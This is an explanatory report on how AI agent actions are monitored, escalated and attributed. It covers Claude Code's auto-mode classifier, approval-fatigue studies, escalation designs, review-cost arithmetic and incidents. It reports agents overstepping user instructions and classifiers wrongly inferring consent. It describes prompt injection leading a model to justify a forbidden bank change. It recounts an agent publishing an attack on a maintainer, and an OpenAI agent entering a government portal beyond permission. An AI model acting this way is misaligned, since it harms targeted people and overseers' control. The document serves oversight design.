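The second model works in two stages. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it wants to block, it examines the action again at greater length and may let it through. Anthropic reports how often each arrangement was wrong:

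| Test set | Size | Type of error | Quick check alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' real tool calls | 10,000 | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes auto mode much less annoying but somewhat less safe. Without it, auto mode would block roughly one in twelve harmless actions, and developers would probably switch it off.

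The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic found these cases because an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so the set leaves out dangerous actions nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to the action. Anthropic says that auto mode is not "a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

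Wrong blocks matter more when nobody is present. If the invoice agent ran under the same rules and made two calls per invoice that the second model had to judge, it would make 4,800 such calls in a night. At a rate of 0.4%, the second model would wrongly block about 19 of them. One more block would reach the limit of 20 and end the run, even if the agent had done nothing wrong.

Outside groups have also tested auto mode. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, ran artificial attacks against it for Anthropic. The second model's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Another test, AmPermBench, covered 253 actions that change something, across 128 prompts. According to *SteerBench-Work* (2026), AmPermBench's main result concerned unsafe actions that auto mode failed to block. Its prompts deliberately left the user's wishes unclear, so its results are not comparable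 with Anthropic's.

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced the feature as a research preview and recommended using it in isolated environments. In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers. It has been the built-in starting mode on every plan since version 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

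### How many dangerous commands people catch

To justify the new default, Anthropic had a research vendor pay 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with Claude Code. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving that prompt did no damage. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them but not what it was measuring.

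The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Human review would have added little to auto mode, because the testers refused only six commands that auto mode allowed. Neither the testers nor auto mode stopped the other 110.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is the clearest evidence of approval fatigue in Anthropic's data, although the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue during the session cannot explain why people missed about 83% near the start. They may not have understood the commands, or may have already had the habit of clicking "approve". They were also working in a test environment, where they had less to lose than on their own projects.

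Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the experiment's findings, but developers chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. Because the percentages cover only flagged sessions, they don't show how often such harm occurs in ordinary use.

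People did better in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the 18 actions the assistant proposed went beyond the user's instructions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

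The 34 participants who were asked to approve each action blocked the seven unrequested actions 59.6% of the time. Most participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many people might welcome. Excluding that call, they approved the unrequested actions about 32% of the time.

Yan's participants had an easier task than Anthropic's testers. They made only 18 decisions, and each prompt described the action in plain language. More than a third of the actions were unrequested, which often reminded participants that the assistant might overstep. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones, which is closer to what a reviewer faces at work.

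In another group, a model screened the actions first and sent ten of them to the participants, including all seven unrequested ones. Participants approved the unrequested actions 46% of the time. Even a model that detects every problem gives limited protection if it leaves the decision to someone who approves the action. Auto mode avoids some of this problem by blocking the action and leaving the agent to find another way.

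A third group set its own standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Participants chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions the assistant asked about. They blocked less than either of the other groups but felt just as much in control.

### What the prompt shows

People may catch more problems when they can understand what they are approving. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans but only 3% of its individual permission requests. A plan describes the whole task in ordinary language, while a permission request may contain one line of code. The comparison is imperfect, since a developer can reject a safe plan because she prefers a different design.

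*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents damaging files, found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the prompt contained too little information, usually because it showed the command but not its effect on the files. Someone who approves a script by name, for instance, can't see what the script contains. Like other incident collections, these reports leave out cases where users refused permission.

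If the invoice agent asked a clerk to approve "update supplier 2207", the request would be almost useless. If it asked to "change the bank account for Miller Plumbing from the one we have paid since 2019 to a new one, as requested in tonight's email", the clerk could judge the request within seconds and would know to telephone the plumber.

### The autonomy study

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined what users do outside experiments. It covers millions of interactions from Claude Code and from Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build their own agents on Claude. The researchers had whole sessions from Claude Code, so they could follow how a user's behaviour changed with experience. The API data covered a wider range of work, but only as isolated tool calls. To protect privacy, the researchers had Claude classify the conversations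 instead of reading them themselves.

New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

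The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, so the developer may well still be watching. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to more than 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat.

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of these stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval before acting. It does not necessarily stop at the right moments. Anthropic acknowledges that some questions may be unnecessary, and an agent that has misunderstood a task may proceed without asking.

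The researchers estimated that only 0.8% of actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This figure comes from 998,481 tool calls on the public API, so it does not describe Claude Code. Nearly half of those calls were for software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version. Even at that rate, the invoice agent would take about 38 irreversible actions in a night if it made 4,800 calls.

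Claude also had to judge, from a single call and its context, whether an action could be undone. The PocketOS case showed that this may not be enough information, because whether a deletion can be undone may depend on the host's rules.

On the same API, 73% of calls appeared to involve a person in some way. The researchers treat this as an upper bound, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex.

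### Supervising by exception, or no longer looking

Anthropic thinks that experienced users have stopped approving each action and instead watch the work as a whole, stepping in when something goes wrong. More frequent interruptions are consistent with this, and a person who has seen hundreds of sessions probably recognises trouble sooner.

But interruptions could also rise without users becoming more attentive. A developer who approves each action can object by refusing a prompt. Once she turns the prompts off, her only way to object is to interrupt, so the same objections count as interruptions. Anthropic notes that experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction. Many interruptions have little to do with catching errors. In 17% of them Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone.

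The averages could also hide two kinds of experienced user. If half of them watched closely and interrupted 18% of turns while the other half never looked, the overall rate would still be 9%.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, supports parts of both explanations. Fifty-seven percent said they watched their agents' output and intervened when needed. Yet of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Code review would not reveal that an agent had deleted a customer's data while writing good code.

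Developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did. This counts against the idea that experienced users supervise by exception, because people who check only exceptions need a reliable way to find out about them.

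Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the survey cannot show how many bad actions they missed.

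The same developer may also check an agent's work closely on one task and barely at all on another. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). How closely the practitioners checked an agent depended on their trust in it, the importance of the task, the possible consequences and how much time they had. The study warns software makers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because they may only reflect fatigue. If a clerk approves 40 ledger entries in a row, for example, the software should not stop asking for her approval as a result.

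To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know which turns people interrupt, as well as how often. If experienced users supervise by exception, they should interrupt harmful turns far more often than harmless ones, and soon enough to prevent the damage. If they have stopped looking, their interruptions should have little to do with whether a turn is harmful.

Researchers could find out by repeating the test that involved 1,053 testers, this time on developers' real projects, with the developers' consent and with prompts switched off. The software would occasionally display a dangerous command without running it, and record whether the developer stopped the agent and how long that took. Following the same people from their tenth session to their 750th would show whether they changed or the cautious ones stopped using Claude Code.

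Anthropic may already have some of the necessary data. It has graded the harm in flagged sessions, and it can see when users interrupt. It could count how often users stopped the agent before the harmful action, after it, or not at all, and compare new users with experienced ones. A company with an overnight agent could keep the same count for its own staff, but it would first need software that alerts someone while the agent is working.

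## Four research proposals for deciding when an agent must ask

People catch few dangerous actions when an agent asks them to approve everything. If the agent asks less often, somebody has to decide in advance which actions a person should see. Four papers from 2026 propose different ways to make that decision. Only one reports test results, from 40 runs.

The same request can show how the designs differ. At two in the morning, when nobody is at work, the invoice agent opens an email that appears to come from Miller Plumbing. It says that Miller has changed banks and gives a new account number. The company is due to pay Miller $20,000 on Friday, and the agent has a tool that can change bank details in the supplier file. The email may be genuine, or a fraudster may have written it.

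### Kinds of escalation trigger

Software can check some triggers by reading the tool call, such as a change to a bank account number or a payment above a limit. Other triggers need judgement. Cheng and Cheng (2026), in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, suggest involving a person when the agent's confidence is low, the case is unfamiliar, the financial impact is large or regulations require it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds actions that are irreversible or reach outside the organisation, and leaves low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules.

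It can be hard to tell whether an action is irreversible. Miller's account number can be changed back, but it may not be possible to reverse Friday's payment. A trigger for irreversible actions would catch this change only if somebody had worked out that the payment run uses the account number. A trigger for any change to a bank account number is cruder but more reliable.

The four designs give the decision to different parts of the system:

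| Design | Who decides | What the decision rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Self-check | The model that proposed the change | The company's written rules and the email |
| Fixed rules plus a model | Ordinary software, with a language model for unclear cases | The details of the tool call and, in unclear cases, the context |
| Check after access | Software that combines three sets of rules | What the credential allows, what the agent's owner wants and what the action does |
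| Evidence gate | Software that refuses by default | Signed statements from independent sources |

### An agent that checks its own action

*Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) puts the company's rules into the model's prompt and tells the model to check them before every consequential action. The model then goes ahead, revises its plan or hands the decision to a person. It must hand over the decision if a rule forbids the action outright, the action is irreversible, or it is unclear whether the rules allow the action.

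Some rules apply to every agent, others only to one workflow or one agent, and a few only in temporary conditions such as a supplier disruption. A narrower rule can add restrictions but cannot remove those set by a broader one. Each rule comes with a reason, because Bandara and colleagues expect models, like people, to follow rules more consistently when the reason is explained.

For the Miller email, suppose one rule requires a person to approve new bank details because fraudsters often send false ones. The model will probably apply this rule, suspend the change and write to the clerk. But the same model proposed the change, and the email is still part of its input. If the email also includes the claim that "your accounts team has already confirmed this by phone", the model may conclude that it has the approval it needs and change the account number.

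Bandara and colleagues added their check to a four-agent system that orders stock for supermarkets. They ran four scenarios ten times each, with varied wording, and the agents made the right decision in 38 of the 40 runs. All 19 escalations were warranted, and the check added an average of 0.65 seconds to each action.

One of the two errors was serious. In one run, the agent did not escalate a $45,000 order, although orders above $10,000 needed a person's approval. The model had the right rules and identified the conflict, but reasoned to the wrong conclusion. One miss in ten runs is consistent with a true miss rate from under 1% to about 45%.

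Bandara and colleagues argue that rules the model reasons about produce more robust behaviour than rules enforced from outside. Their test cannot support this claim, because they did not run the same scenarios with rules enforced from outside. They recommend adding fixed enforcement where a company needs the same decision every time, and they acknowledge that prompt injection could lead the model to justify a forbidden action.

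### Fixed rules, with a model for unclear cases

*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) moves the check into a separate policy layer. If an action breaks a "hard" rule, the software blocks it or sends it to a person. Breaking a "soft" rule produces a warning, which a language model can weigh against the context before the action goes ahead. The paper's examples include a hard rule for payments above a threshold and a soft one for trades in volatile shares.

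None of their examples covers bank details, so the company would have to write its own hard rule that any call changing a bank account number waits for a person. The email's wording could not then affect the decision, and the clerk would find the request in the morning. With a soft rule, the email might influence the second model as much as it did the first.

A hard rule also covers only the routes its author thought of. If the agent has another tool that merges duplicate suppliers, a merge could replace Miller's account number without triggering the rule.

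Cheng and colleagues have not deployed the framework or compared it with anything. They illustrate it with an email agent whose activity log shows it waiting for approval "after email is generated". The log also shows that a language model decided whether the email had been generated, which ordinary code could have checked.

The earlier paper by Cheng and Cheng suggests that repeated approvals of similar actions may show that a company can safely automate those actions. The repeated approvals may also be a sign of approval fatigue.

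### A check after the agent has access

An agent with permission to issue refunds up to a certain amount may still need a manager's consent for a particular refund. Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026) use this example in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* to argue for another check between permission and action. Kaul and Lan work at eBay.

The AgentBound framework applies three sets of rules to each action. The first covers what the agent's credential allows. The second is a constitution, written and signed by the owner, that states when the agent may act alone. The third belongs to the system that the action would change, and describes how risky and reversible each kind of action is. Each set produces a verdict of permit, review or deny, and the strictest verdict applies. A person can approve an action marked for review but cannot overturn a denial.

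In the Miller case, the credential permits changes to supplier records, but the owner's constitution requires a review of new bank details, so the change waits for the clerk. An advantage over a single list of rules is that the supplier system's own rules could still require the review if the owner had forgotten that rule.

But nothing in the three sets shows whether the email is genuine. If the clerk approves a forged request, AgentBound allows the change and issues a signed receipt showing which version of each rule applied. The receipt would help an investigator but would not recover the $20,000.

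AgentBound also covers agents that start work with no person present. The owner grants a long-term authorisation that the agent cannot use directly. At the start of each run, the software uses this authorisation to create a short-lived credential tied to the latest constitution, so if the owner adds a rule about bank details in the afternoon, it applies to that night's invoices.

Kaul and colleagues have designed a benchmark that would measure, among other things, the share of forbidden actions that get through, but they report no results yet. They also say that AgentBound does not defend against prompt injection and cannot control an agent that can bypass it, as the PocketOS agent could have.

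### Evidence before an irreversible act

A doctor needs a valid licence and a check for dangerous interactions before prescribing a controlled drug, however good her reasoning is. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) applies this principle to AI agents. An agent can plan freely but cannot carry out a high-risk action itself. It collects evidence and delivers it to a central hub, which controls the action.

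The Miller request would go through these steps:

1. The agent asks the hub to change the account number. The hub gives the request a unique ID and lists the evidence it needs.
2. The agent contacts the sources on the list. The company might require one statement from a bank service that checks who holds the new account, and another from Miller itself, through a contact already on file.
3. Each source signs its answer together with the ID and an expiry time, so the agent cannot alter the answer or reuse it for another supplier.
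4. The hub checks the signatures, IDs and expiry times, then applies a fixed policy to the answers. It refuses the change if anything is missing.
5. If everything is in order, the hub makes the change or gives the agent permission for that change alone.

If the email is forged, the bank service should report that someone else holds the account, and the hub refuses the change without anyone having to spot the fraud. If the email is genuine, the change can go through without human review. However, Miller is unlikely to answer at two in the morning, so the agent would have to try again later or ask the clerk.

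The hub can verify that a source signed a statement but not that the statement is true. If the fraudster has taken over Miller's login to the supplier website, the hub receives a false confirmation with a valid signature. The facts may also change between the check and the action, although a short expiry time reduces that risk. An agent could break a harmful plan into steps that each pass the hub's checks. The company still has to decide which actions go through the hub, since collecting several statements for every routine entry would be slow and expensive.

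Salfeld-Nebgen has published working proof-of-concept code, with examples from software deployment and medical prescribing. The paper gives no measurements of how many errors the gate would stop or how long it would take.

### When a review is worth its cost

All four designs leave the company to decide which changes deserve a person's time. A simple rule is to escalate a change when

r × p × L > c

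Here p is the chance that the change is wrong, L is the loss if it is, r is the share of errors a reviewer catches, and c is the cost of a review. Without a review, the company loses p × L on average. The reviewer prevents a share r of that loss.

Suppose that 0.5% of changes to bank details are wrong, each wrong change costs $20,000, and reviewers catch half the errors. A review takes four minutes and costs $8. That is $120 an hour, which is high for a clerk but allows for the cost of the interruption. The review is worth 0.5 × 0.005 × $20,000 = $50, so the agent should escalate the change. If a wrong change cost only $50, the review would be worth about 12 cents and the change should proceed. A review breaks even when a wrong change costs $3,200.

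*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same rule for a reviewer who is always right (r = 1). *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) studies agents that refer decisions to a more capable agent and, like the rule above, accounts for the reviewer's reliability. Its final-step threshold matches that rule if the reviewer never rejects a correct change. Under this threshold, an agent should not ask a reviewer who is less reliable than the agent itself.

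When the change concerns bank details, the loss in the $50 case can be far more than the next invoice, because it includes everything the company pays into the wrong account before somebody notices. A fraudster could request the change while Miller is owed $50 and wait for a larger bill.

### Estimating the chance of error

An agent's own estimate of p is a poor guide. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on tasks such as predicting whether a lender would approve a loan or whether a hotel guest would cancel. The models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition. Some acted on predictions little better than a coin toss, while others usually asked for help even when the prompt indicated high accuracy.

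Models can learn to apply the rule if the prompt includes the numbers they need. After training, one small model chose correctly under the rule almost every time when it was told how accurate its prediction was likely to be. Without that figure, it made its own estimates and chose correctly about 84% of the time.

An agent's average accuracy is also not enough to determine how much of its work people must review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. Reaching the same reliability required people to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. The system that needed less review was presumably better at separating its doubtful cases from its sound ones.

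A company may have too few cases to measure p. If it changes the bank details of 60 suppliers a year and 0.5% of the changes are wrong, it will see about one error every three years. It can instead calculate how high p must be for a review to pay for itself. With the other figures from the Miller example, that is more than one wrong change in 1,250. The company can probably tell whether its error rate is above that threshold without knowing p exactly.

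The share of errors that reviewers catch also varies. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6%, which would make the Miller review worth $13.60, still more than it costs. Late in a session they caught only about 5%, which would make the review worth $5, and under the rule the company would skip it. The change would be just as risky, so the company would need a better review, such as a phone call to Miller, or would have to delay the payment.

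Reviewers cannot reliably judge their own performance. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code that passed the automated checks. They fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the fault and 5.8 minutes on the others, so a higher r may come with a higher c.

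*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends adding known errors to the approval queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. A company could do this with false bank details, provided its software never carries out the planted changes.

### Small changes that add up

The rule lets the agent make a $50 change without asking, even if it makes a thousand of them in one night. If errors are independent, about five of the thousand will be wrong and cost $250 in total, while reviewing all thousand would cost $8,000. But if the agent repeats a single mistake, all thousand could be wrong and cost $50,000. The company therefore needs a cumulative cap, which limits the total the agent can change before a person reviews its work.

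*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 at a time and $250 a day. Three $90 purchases in one day are each within the $100 limit, but they total $270, which exceeds the daily limit. A check that examines only one purchase at a time cannot detect this, however accurate it is.

The timing of the check matters too. In another of their examples, an insurer requires a manager to look at any customer with more than $250,000 in past losses. The agent checks when the file shows $210,000 and approves an automatic quote. A later document adds $75,000, but nothing repeats the check. The software should recalculate the total just before it acts.

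*Bounded Agents*, a 2026 paper on delegation between agents, proposes limits on both the number of irreversible effects and the total damage an agent could do. Software outside the agent keeps the running totals, and the agent cannot raise its own limits. For example, the invoice agent might be allowed $10,000 of unreviewed changes a night. Like Knight Capital's trading limits, this cap only works if software enforces it.

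A cap that is too low stops the agent from doing its job, and one that is too high gives little protection. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) also warns that an attacker could trick the agent into using up its allowance, which would block legitimate work. It proposes that the agent ask a person for more when the allowance runs out.

### Three hundred questions a day

The rule treats every review separately, so it can recommend more reviews than anyone has time for. If an agent handles 2,400 invoices a night and escalates only one in eight, it produces 300 reviews a day. At four minutes each, they take 20 hours, which is a full day's work for two and a half people.

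If the reviewers spend only one minute on each change, they will finish in five hours but will probably catch fewer errors. They would do better to start with the changes where review saves the most money per minute and leave the others on hold. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends monitoring how long requests have been waiting, and pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers when the queue grows too long.

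### What an escalation message must contain

In the design by Bandara and colleagues, an escalation message describes the intended action, the rule that triggered the escalation and the model's reasoning. Cheng and Cheng would also include the state of the task and the agent's confidence. For the Miller request, a message could contain all of this and still give the clerk no way to tell whether the email was genuine. She needs facts she can check without relying on the agent:

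| What the message should give | Example |
|---|---|
| The exact change | Replace Miller Plumbing's account ending 4417, in use since 2019, with one ending 0926 |
| What depends on it | A $20,000 payment on Friday |
| Why the agent stopped | A person must approve new bank details |
| Where the request came from | The full email and the sender's address |
| What the agent assumed or could not confirm | It assumed that the sender works for Miller, and nobody at Miller has confirmed the change |
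| How to check | Call the number in the supplier file, which the agent cannot edit, and ignore any number in the email |
| The choices and the deadline | Approve, refuse or hold the payment by noon on Thursday |

Some evidence supports listing the agent's assumptions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to judge answers from a web-browsing agent. Participants recognised 65% of the wrong answers when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, compared with 39% when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps. The study was small and used different tasks for each format, so the difference is only suggestive.

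When the researchers built a new interface from these findings, participants found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate. They were also more confident in the answers when they missed an error.

Participants in the earlier comparison often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. The model's reasoning could mislead the clerk in the same way, particularly if it repeats the fraudster's explanation. The message should therefore put the email and account numbers first and the reasoning last.

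Some participants in the same research also wanted options besides accepting or rejecting the agent's suggestion. The most useful one for the clerk is to hold the payment while she calls Miller.

The message must also include what will happen if nobody answers by the deadline. Here the old bank details should stay in place. If the email was forged, Friday's payment will still reach Miller. If it was genuine, Miller may still have access to the old account. If Miller has closed that account, the bank will normally return the money.

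## Who answers for an agent: the Matplotlib dispute and agent identity systems

An escalation message helps only if it reaches somebody who is responsible for the agent. In February 2026 an AI agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer programmer, and he did not know whom to complain to. The person running the agent stayed silent for six days and then came forward anonymously.

### The agent that attacked a maintainer

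Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. An agent named MJ Rathbun used the account crabby-rathbun on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to offer the project a small speed improvement. The agent ran on OpenClaw, as did TomWikiAssist and Summer Yue's inbox agent. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026) describes the code as clearly AI-generated.

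Shambaugh closed the request. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, his account of the dispute, he explains that Matplotlib wants a person involved in every new contribution and that he had set this task aside for beginners. The agent responded with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words that accused him by name of prejudice. The AI Incident Database dates the incident to 11 February.

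About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent. The technology site Ars Technica then published an article about the dispute that quoted him as saying things AI had made up. The site later retracted it. The agent posted an apology but left the attack online.

The agent was active on GitHub for 59 hours without a break, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and published the attack about eight hours in. Shambaugh takes this as good evidence that the agent was working by itself, though somebody could have told it at the start to hit back at critics.

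The operator eventually sent Shambaugh an explanation, which he published in a later post, archived by the AI Incident Database as *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The operator called the agent a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. When the agent reported comments on its code, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared, and responded to the complaints by telling the agent to "act more professional". The operator did not explain in the statement why the agent kept running for another six days.

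Outsiders cannot check this account. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an agent. He was the target of the attack, so his estimates are not independent, but he sets out the evidence for each possibility.

Before the operator appeared, Shambaugh had asked anyone claiming the agent to prove it by posting a unique key from one of its accounts. A test like this confirms that someone controls an agent without revealing their name. That is enough to get the agent stopped, but not to hold anyone responsible for the damage. The account became inactive after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down.

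The companies that supplied the models could not easily help either. The operator had switched between several companies' models, so no single company could see everything the agent did.

### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the government agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI had built the agent and was running it, so there was no doubt about who was responsible once the breach came to light. But OpenAI did not know what its agent had done until August.

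Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs most of the sequence of events from almost 100 pages of messages that the government released in November. The dates are in Australian time, so the breach is on 19 June, though other reports give 18 June.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent, which was researching medical spending, retrieved public and non-public data from the portal |
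| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team had found and documented the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed a Services Australia inbox meant for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff saw the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | They confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach |
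| 24 September | The government announced it |
| 6 October | OpenAI apologised at a parliamentary hearing |

The harm appears to have been small. OpenAI told Information Age that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, and that the agent had obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). The government also called the impact minor, but it set up a taskforce and a forensic investigation. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted the inquiry to examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

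Nearly eight weeks passed before OpenAI found the breach, and another four before it told anyone at Services Australia. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the hearing that the company had waited those four weeks because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

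Services Australia could not protect its portal from a weakness it had not heard of. There is still a case for checking before warning an agency, because a vague warning can send it looking for a problem that does not exist. OpenAI now says it will notify people before it fully understands an incident. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that the company told the government of New South Wales about a later breach within 48 hours.

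Shambaugh knew at once what the agent had done but not who ran it. In the Medicare case, the owner would have been easy to identify, but for weeks nobody knew there was anything to investigate. A company that names an owner for its invoice agent has addressed only the first problem. The owner also needs alerts, an audit log, and instructions on whom to tell about a problem and how soon.

### Four roles in the word "owner"

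The word "owner" can refer to whoever built the agent, whoever runs it, the person on whose behalf it acts, or whoever can withdraw its authority. One hobbyist may fill nearly all of these roles. In a company they usually belong to different people:

| Role | MJ Rathbun | The Medicare agent | The overnight invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who built it | The developers of OpenClaw and of several models, and the operator who configured it | OpenAI | A software supplier and the company's own developers |
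| Who runs it | The anonymous operator | OpenAI | The IT department |
| On whose behalf it acts | The operator | OpenAI's researchers | Accounts payable |
| Who can withdraw its authority | The operator; GitHub could also close its account | OpenAI; Services Australia could only close the portal | The head of accounts payable, or whoever manages access to the ledger |

Even the first row can be hard to fill in. MJ Rathbun's personality came from a text file that both the operator and the agent could edit. The file included the line "Don't stand down", and the operator did not know when that line appeared. Even if the agent wrote it, the operator had allowed the agent to rewrite its own instructions unsupervised.

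The roles matter most when something goes wrong. Suppose the invoice agent starts entering delivery dates as due dates. The developers can fix the fault, perhaps by next week. The IT department can stop the agent tonight but may not know that the dates are wrong. A clerk in accounts payable would recognise the mistake but may have no way to stop the agent. If the company's list of agents names only an "owner", the clerk may ring a developer who has no access to the ledger.

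*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents in a live laboratory, defines an owner as the person who sets up an agent, controls its environment and can revoke its permissions. It calls the company that supplies the model the provider and everyone else a non-owner. These definitions work for an agent with a single user. For the invoice agent, the most important person to name is the one who both answers for its work and can have it stopped, because neither the responsibility nor the power is much use without the other.

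### A token with two names

Companies often let several programs share one account because it is easier to set up. If three agents and two old scripts all enter invoices as "finance-service", the ledger's log shows that name for every invoice, whichever program entered it. Giving every agent its own identity solves part of this problem, because the log then shows which agent acted.

It still does not show whom the agent was acting for. A delegation token can identify both the agent and the person it acts for. Many companies already use OAuth, a set of standards that lets a person authorize one program to act for her in another without sharing her password. An extension, RFC 8693, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2020, describes how a program can exchange the tokens it holds for a new one with a narrower purpose.

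Suppose a clerk called Dana Ortiz asks the invoice agent one afternoon to enter a plumber's bill for 1,450 euros. The exchange goes like this:

1. Dana has logged in, so the software around the agent holds a token that proves who she is. The standard calls this the subject token.
2. The software also holds a token that proves which agent it is running, called the actor token.
3. It sends both to the company's login server and asks for a token that will let the agent enter invoices in the ledger.
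4. The server checks that both tokens are genuine and that this agent may act for Dana. Her token can itself list who may act for her, in a field called "may_act".
5. The server signs a new token and returns it. The agent's software presents it to the ledger with the tool call.

The new token consists of short statements called claims:

| Claim | Value in this example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| iss | company-login | The server that issued the token |
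| aud | ledger | The system that should accept it |
| sub | dana.ortiz | The person on whose behalf the agent acts |
| act | invoice-agent-07 | The party that is acting |
| scope | enter-invoices | What the token allows |
| exp | 16:20 | When it expires |

The server has signed the token, so the agent cannot replace Dana's name with her manager's or extend the time limit. If the agent tries to use the token to change a supplier's bank details, the ledger should reject the request because the token's scope covers only invoice entries.

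The two kinds of account leave different entries in the audit log:

| | Shared account | Delegation token |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 16:12 | 16:12 |
| Change | Plumber's bill, 14,500 euros | Plumber's bill, 14,500 euros |
| Made by | finance-service | invoice-agent-07 |
| On behalf of | Not recorded | dana.ortiz |

Whoever investigates the extra zero can now list everything else invoice-agent-07 entered that day and ask Dana what she requested. With the shared account, they would first have to work out which of five programs made the entry.

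A company can lose this advantage through careless configuration. RFC 8693 also allows impersonation, in which the new token contains Dana's name but not the agent's. The ledger then treats the agent as Dana, and its log records the agent's changes as hers. The same happens if the token contains both names but the log keeps only Dana's.

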